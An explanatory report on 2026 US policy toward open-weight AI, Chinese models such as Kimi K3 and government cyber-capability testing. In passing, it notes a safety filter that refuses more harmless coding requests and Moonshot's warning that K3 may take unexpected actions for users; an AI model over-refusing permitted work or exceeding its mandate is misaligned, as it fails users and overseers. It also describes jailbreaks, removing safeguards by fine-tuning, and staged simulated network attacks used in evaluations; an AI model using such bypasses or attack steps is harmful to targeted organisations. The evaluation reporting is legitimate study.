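# The July 2026 open letter for open-weight AI and the White House debate over Chinese models

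## Open-weight models and US policy before July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking US policymakers not to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download. Reports had emerged four days earlier that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after publication, but Anthropic did not, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported.

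### Weights, downloads and closed services

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer's software adjusts the weights during training on a vast quantity of text, and they then determine how the model responds to what a user types. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models are closed, which means that the companies keep the weights on servers they control, and users send questions and get answers through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone with suitable hardware to download.

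*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes the consequences of releasing a model's weights. People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers or on rented ones, so a hospital or a bank need not send its records to the developer. They can also change the model. Fine-tuning trains it a little further on new material, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. All of this takes far less money, computing power and skill than training a model from scratch. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning too, but through their own API, where they can monitor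 what customers do and refuse requests.

Users can also fine-tune away an open-weight model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks, and then share the modified model. Users "jailbreak" closed models by getting past their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer can respond. When Anthropic learned of a jailbreak in June 2026 (described below), it trained a new filter within weeks and applied it to every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

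A developer also cannot take back weights it has released. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, could delete a file, but those who already have it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. Nvidia and its co-signers conceded in their letter that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. However, NTIA noted that very large models, and models in heavy use, are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. If a model is too big to run outside a data centre, a government therefore keeps some control in practice over who can run it, even after the weights are published.

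"Open-source AI" is a stricter term than "open-weight". Properly used, it means that the developer releases the weights along with enough code and information about the training data for others to study how the model was made and rebuild it. OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, qualifies because the institute published the training data and code as well as the weights. The Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI are only open-weight, because anyone can download them but Moonshot has not released its training data. The press often ignores the difference. For example, O'Brien (2026), in the Associated Press report *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, used "open-source" for the Moonshot model on which Anysphere, a San Francisco startup, had based the latest version of its coding tool Cursor.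 US officials also tend to write "open-source and open-weight" as if it were a single category.

### The official line in 2024 and 2025

The US government first took a considered position on open-weight models under President Biden, who in October 2023 ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. The report covered large general-purpose models that could be put to seriously dangerous uses, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons or automating cyberattacks. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that publishing the weights adds to what closed models and other existing technology already pose. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted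 or that they would never be warranted.

The first half of that finding made the headlines. *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (O'Brien, 2024) presented the report as White House support for open models, which was fair as long as readers remembered the qualifier "right now". NTIA wanted the government to keep monitoring open models, measure how long they took to match the abilities of the best closed ones, and set thresholds for acting. Limiting access to models remained a possible response. The agency also admitted a weakness in this plan, which was that proof that a model's weights were too dangerous to publish might emerge only after somebody had published them.

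Open models had supporters in both parties. JD Vance, then Donald Trump's running mate, had already spoken up for open-source AI and warned that the heads of large technology companies were pushing for regulation that would entrench their position. When Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's order, and his administration went further than NTIA had. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, gave several reasons for backing open models in a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Startups could build on them without depending on a closed supplier. Businesses and government bodies could use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics needed the weights for rigorous experiments. Open models might also become global standards, which gave them "geostrategic value", and the White House wanted the leading ones to be American.

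The White House's AI Action Plan left developers to decide whether to open or close their models, but called on the federal government to create a "supportive environment" for open ones, including cheaper access to computing power for startups and academics. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* noted that NTIA, which had weighed restrictions on open models a year earlier, would now help spread them among small and medium-sized businesses.

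Even so, the endorsement was somewhat surprising. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States gave away. The plan addressed that worry only marginally, by telling the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Its section on open models did not address what Washington should do if the leading ones turned out to be Chinese, although officials were considering measures against Chinese models that year.

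### From the April memo to the June order

The first step of 2026 was a memo about distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, sent it to federal departments on 23 April. He wrote that foreign entities, most of them in China, were distilling American frontier models (the most capable in existence) on an industrial scale. Asia Times quoted him as saying that they avoided detection by using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. He acknowledged that the resulting models fell short of the originals.

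He proposed mild remedies, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists as sharing intelligence with American AI companies, helping them coordinate, working out best practices for defence, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The Next Web noted that the memo stated policy but imposed no sanctions. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had gone a little further by advancing a bill to authorise sanctions against companies that extract capabilities from American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

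Kratsios was defending closed American models, and none of the remedies he listed affected the right to publish weights. But DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the companies that American developers had accused by name, all publish weights, and American firms use them. Cursor and other US products were built on Chinese open-weight models, and Just Security, which favoured tough measures, acknowledged that full blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for the firms behind such products.

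The second step concerned American models. Earlier in the spring, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security holes in software. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026, *Emergency Pod*) that the model's arrival "did cause a sea change in Washington". Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced models on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

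Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), government agencies test the cyber capabilities of AI models in a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, chosen jointly with the government. All of this is voluntary, and the order cannot, by its own terms, be read to authorise mandatory licences for developing, publishing or distributing models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recorded that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14. The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, which became the August framework.

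The order does not mention open weights. Its procedure assumes that a model is released in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners and later to everyone else. A developer of open-weight models could let officials test a model before publication, but could not stage access after publishing the weights.

Observers disagreed about how much the order had changed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) saw a marked departure from a largely hands-off approach, whereas Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) took the opposite view. Insurance Journal's reading fit the order's text better, since the order required nothing of companies, but that reading held for only ten days.

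### Mythos, Fable and the split among Trump's allies

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had heavy safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government cited national security and used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

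Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier US use of export controls of this kind. The order was new because the government used the power overnight, by private letter, against a product already on sale. However, McGuire told Schneider that the Biden administration had already written rules on exporting AI models, which the Trump administration was not enforcing.

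The government pulled Fable 5 because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in these results, and the Commerce Department did not set out its concern in detail even in its letter to the company. If the tests are right, though, the government pulled an American closed model over something that a Chinese competitor's model could also do.

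Some technologists blamed Anthropic's trouble on its own constant warnings about AI. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) included a Financial Times count in which risk, regulation and restrictions accounted for 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and its chief executive in 2026, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations have Mythos 5 back. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. It also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable future models. The government kept its new role after the ban ended. Officials had meanwhile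 asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, which went at first only to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

By then the president's technology allies were arguing in public. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Sacks wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to make innovation the way to win the AI race, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the order, was on the other side, as was White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who praised the way government and industry had worked together. Investors mostly complained of unpredictability. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but found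 it hard to build against "a moving target". Axios also noted that American laboratories might now face a speed limit that did not apply to their Chinese rivals, just as use of Chinese open models was surging among customers trying to cut costs.

None of these interventions had involved an open-weight model, but the reasoning behind them could extend to one. If a narrow jailbreak was enough to pull Fable 5, a model whose safeguards any downloader could remove would fare worse by the same standard. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the July letter as an attempt to forestall that conclusion, and thought the worry reasonable after what had happened to Fable. McGuire had already reached the conclusion in mid-June, telling Schneider that if one took the administration's approach at face value, "I don't see how you could possibly permit an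 open-source ..." He supposed that open models were about a year behind, which left roughly eight months before the question became practical.

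## Kimi K3 and the gap between Chinese and US models

McGuire's guess that open models were about a year behind soon seemed to overstate the US lead. A month after he made it, on 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 through its own apps and API. It promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and did. K3 was in practice a closed model for those eleven days, when much of the alarm arose and the British and American governments jointly tested it.

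### What Moonshot launched

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, compared this with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 753 billion for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, made by the Beijing company Z.ai. K3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that much of the network is divided into sub-networks called experts. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), each token (a word or part of one) passes through only 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion parameters. This saves computation but little memory, because the machine must keep all the experts loaded. At four bits per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running it on 64 or more linked AI chips. K3 is therefore free to download but takes something like a data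 centre to run. By NTIA's reasoning, governments keep some control over models this large.

K3's licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model, TechInformed reported, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry its branding. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt from both requirements.

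Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and warned that the model might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 third, behind those two models. It scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3 came second to Fable 5 on long office projects and first on automating work across business software. But on factual questions that it could not answer correctly, it guessed 51% of the time, up from 39% for its predecessor, K2.6.

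K3's most flattering result came from Arena, an evaluator that has people compare models' work without knowing which model produced it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that developers on Arena preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see.

Axios began that story by saying that K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost", but later noted that it was not the bargain people expected of a Chinese model. The second statement is better supported. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares K3's prices with those of its rivals. It also covers the total cost of running the Intelligence Index tests, because a low price per token can mislead when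 a model uses many tokens to reach an answer. K3 used about 130 million tokens on the tests, against a median of 63 million.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of running the index tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
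| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3 cost less than the closed models nearest to it in ability, but it was the slowest model in the comparison. It was 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol on these figures, but only about 10% cheaper on the cost per task that Artificial Analysis published at launch. Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2, which were slightly less capable, cost less than a third as much as K3 to test. Taboga concluded that K3's ability and price were both near the frontier.

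### Why the launch caused alarm

Around the release of K3, from 15 to 17 July, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 3.1%, almost exactly as much as it had in January 2025 after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Nvidia lost 4.6%, compared with 17.0% after R1, when DeepSeek's claims of very cheap training made investors doubt future demand for chips. Two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI (the listed name of Z.ai) and MiniMax, lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga thinks investors concluded that the market had gained another credible supplier, which most hurt companies with little to sell besides a model. He does not claim that K3 caused the falls, because over the same days companies reported earnings, chip stocks fell more widely and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran.

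Moonshot's fast progress gave American AI companies reason to worry. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 had overtaken the standard version of Opus 4.8, which Axios said had been a frontier model "just weeks ago". Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that the US labs were "clearly worried", and that their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open-weight models. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

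Moonshot's promise to release K3's weights made the launch more pressing for officials. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and now anyone would soon be able to download K3, which ranked two places below it. The White House also accused Moonshot of distilling American models and of training K3 on banned American chips. However, none of the launch-week rankings measured hacking skill, which was the Commerce Department's concern about Fable.

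### The joint test of 23 July

Two government bodies, CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested that skill within a week. They published their preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and updated it on 12 August. They ran two main tests.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent security holes in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the hole, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for the stages it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier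 US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The agencies estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, then has to steal passwords, move from machine to machine, tamper with the company's software pipeline and finally extract data. Over ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. As TechInformed pointed out, the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 is less than half of the work. But K3 finished the whole attack once. Four closed models had done so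 in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from those models.

The simulated company also had no defenders or defensive software, models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had given it access. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

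The comparison with "the most cyber-capable models" also makes K3 look further behind the closed models on general sale than it was. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, two of those models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 38% and 41% on ExploitBench, again without their outer safeguards. K3's 32% is not far below those scores. The comparison is only rough, as GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that assessment and 24% in the joint one.

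### Two earlier studies and two readings

The CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2 also shows that the measured gap depends on the choice of test. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam scoring that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber skills, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2.

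GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on public tests of mathematics and science. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. Developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train it on the answers, but they can't do either with questions they have never seen. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own test.

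UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), also from July, was the institute's first public estimate of the gap. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. On the longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. UK AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that it had not tried hard to maximize the open models' performance, and that the result did not predict whether they would match the leap in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

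Commentators drew opposite lessons from these results. McGuire told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that the joint test put K3 about six months behind in cyber skills. He used the figure to dispute Moonshot's claims and to argue that the United States still led. The published assessment gives no figure in months, though readers can estimate one from its chart of US and Chinese trends. McGuire wanted Washington to use the lead while it lasted by cutting Chinese models off from American businesses and chips.

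Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had the most alarmed reaction. He wrote about UK AISI's study and the K3 launch in *Import AI 465*, before the weights were released. He thought the main point was that the gap was shrinking between models that someone could control and models that nobody could. He argued that most AI policy ideas assume a small number of companies that governments can reach, and that publishing a model like K3 breaks that assumption. But he also suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks, and thought open-weight models often generalised less well than their scores implied.

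Both readings fit the evidence. The size of the American lead matters for competition between the two countries, but a small company with poor security has more reason to care about what a downloadable model can do. For that company, one complete network attack in ten attempts is bad news however well the US models scored.

### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

Any reassurance from K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution was short-lived. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about a ninth as many as K3, so it is far easier to run.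 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete working exploits by itself and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, which has no product to sell, had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

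Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October and released as open weights on 4 November. The new model has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, and *JFinBench* (2026), a study of models' performance on Japanese financial exams, describes it as K3 with further training. It was also a third cheaper. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a score of 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at the time. (K3's 57 in July came from an earlier version of the index, so K3.1 Pro's lower number does not mean that it is worse.)

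UK AISI then tested K3.1 Pro on three simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier networks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that the two models performed about equally well, although neither completed the institute's hardest network. In June McGuire had thought that Washington had roughly eight months before it faced an open-weight model comparable to Mythos, but by this test it had less than five.

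### How far behind, and by whose measure

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the gap for longer than most and lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. It measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks, and hacking with a separate cyber index. Lee and Barry (2026) used the cyber index to place GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A study from May 2026, *How far behind are open models?*, instead compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones.

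The most recent estimate of general ability is by the machine-learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps models from different years on one scale. He took an open-weight model's score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Open-weight models | Months behind |
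|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Leading models, on average | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Leading models since January, on average | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | Various | Leading models | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
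| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| UK AISI | December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

These figures do not show a steady trend. UK AISI found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed clearly between 2025 and mid-2026, and judged in December that it had stayed about the same since. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Private tests tend to show longer gaps, which supports Clark's suspicion about tuning and is a reason to treat Raschka's three months as a low estimate.

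The lag also depends on when it is measured. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since its release. A figure taken on release day therefore shows the lag at its smallest. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is longer than these studies can measure.

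He also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, two days after its release. K3.1 Pro was about three months closer to the frontier, so an American company that wanted to run its own model but avoid Chinese ones would have had to give up about three months of progress.

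## The restrictions the Trump administration considered

Parts of the Trump administration had wanted American companies to stop using Chinese models well before K3. On 20 July 2026, four days after K3's launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that officials had considered four ways to do this in 2025 and dropped them all, and that the idea was now gaining support again. When the July letter came out, the government had issued no executive order, regulation or ban, and had adopted none of the measures officials discussed in 2025 or that month. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, complained that most reports buried this.

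### The measures, and who reported them

According to Axios, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. The National Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director considered issuing an advisory about the threat from these companies. The White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for breaches. In the summer of 2025, Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

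The New York Times later reported on the discussions of July 2026, and *The Decoder*'s "Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans" summarises its account. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist (presumably the Entity List again) and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

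| Measure | When officials considered it | Who said so | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List designations | 2025 and July 2026 | An unnamed source for 2025; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, publicly, in 2026 | Anyone exporting to the developer |
| Security advisory | 2025 | The same unnamed source | Nobody |
| Executive order on hosting | 2025 | The same unnamed source | US companies that host Chinese models |
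| Supply-chain rules | Summer 2025 | A second unnamed source | US companies, depending on the rule |
| Sanctions | July 2026 | Bessent, publicly; five unnamed sources | Americans dealing with the developer |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings | July 2026 | Five unnamed sources | US cloud companies |
| Limits on government use | July 2026 | Unnamed sources | Federal agencies |

Most of the reporting on these restrictions is thinly sourced, and only Bessent made his threats under his own name. One person "close to the administration" told Axios about three of the four measures from 2025, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios's questions. Officials then distanced themselves from the report of a possible ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The New York Times spoke to more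 people, over half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry.

The reports also differ on why the earlier efforts failed. Axios wrote that officials who feared stifling innovation had killed all four. But Reuters reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. According to Reuters, the administration held off on listing them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, which relayed the Reuters report, described the listings as in limbo.

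Both accounts may be partly right, but they have different implications for what could happen next. If advocates of light regulation were the obstacle, their departure would matter a lot, and Axios noted that one of them, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left. If the obstacle was diplomacy, the listings depended more on relations with China than on who worked in the White House. Reuters' account is more specific, at least on DeepSeek, because it describes a formal decision that the administration could act on at any time.

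### Would an Entity List designation cut off American users?

Axios wrote that a designation would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", and repeated the phrase that week in *White House draws new AI line on China*. Notebookcheck wrote that it would mean no access to Kimi without a licence. This misstates the law, because the Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, not what they may get from it.

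The list's main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a company by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that the company threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote. Commerce can list a company without first seeking public comment. Anyone sending the company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules then needs a licence, which the government will often presume it should refuse. Federal Register (2025), the notice that added the Chinese developer Zhipu, sets out these rules.

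The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the list, says in its guidance that a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases" from the company. But BIS advises buyers of American-made items from a listed company to check that the items reached the company lawfully, and it treats any transaction with such a company as a "red flag".

Americans kept using the GLM models from Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, after BIS put the company on the Entity List. BIS added Zhipu and nine related firms on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, for helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis, in a statement translated by Geopolitechs. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf integrated Zhipu models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The cryptocurrency exchange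 Coinbase ran GLM-5.2 in production, according to its chief executive in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Hugging Face used the same model on its own hardware to investigate a break-in, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Even CAISI, which belongs to the same department as BIS, downloaded GLM-5.2 to test it.

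Export rules do little to restrict published weights either. *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, excludes unclassified software and technology from the export rules once they are published, with some exceptions. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 to control exports of the most powerful models' weights, but it exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule four months later.

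Commerce also could not simply repeat what it did to Anthropic in June, when it used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that this was lawful even for Fable 5, because a user who prompts the model never sees its weights or source code. An American company that downloads K3 is not exporting anything. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* mocked the "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports".

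A listing would hurt Moonshot itself more. If it were as strict as Zhipu's, American suppliers would in practice be unable to sell Moonshot chips or unpublished software, which could slow work on its next model. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of getting advanced American chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand, so part of the effect would depend on better enforcement of existing controls. Neither the listing nor better enforcement would remove K3 from American servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

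Still, a designation might scare some American companies away from K3, even though the law would let them keep using it. A company's lawyers may treat a red flag much like a prohibition, especially if the company also sells to the government. This is the most charitable reading of Axios' "effectively", but the Zhipu case suggests that the effect is limited.

### Sanctions and the exemption for information

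Sanctions would go further, because they can stop Americans from dealing with a company in either direction. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers them, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives a president who declares a national emergency wide powers over foreign transactions. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that these powers cover dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest, and that US sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services.

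If the Treasury imposed full sanctions on Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay for its API. Large cloud companies would also struggle to offer K3, because its licence requires sellers with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions would prohibit. Moonshot's attempt to earn money from K3 thus makes the model easier to restrict than one released under a fully permissive licence, because American hosts of such a model would not need to sign anything with its developer.

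It is less clear how sanctions would affect a bank that had already downloaded K3 for internal use. The bank would owe Moonshot nothing and would not need to contact it again. The Treasury could argue that Moonshot retained an interest in the weights through its copyright or licence, but it would have to find out which companies had copies to enforce that view.

The government would also face a free-speech objection. The Berman Amendment, a provision of IEEPA, stops the president from using the statute to restrict "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay compares the amendment with the exemption for published software in the export rules, and says both broadly reflect First Amendment values of free access to information. The essay also says Fable 5 and its outputs are arguably informational materials. The company Legion Legaltech had already made that argument in a lawsuit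 against the June directive.

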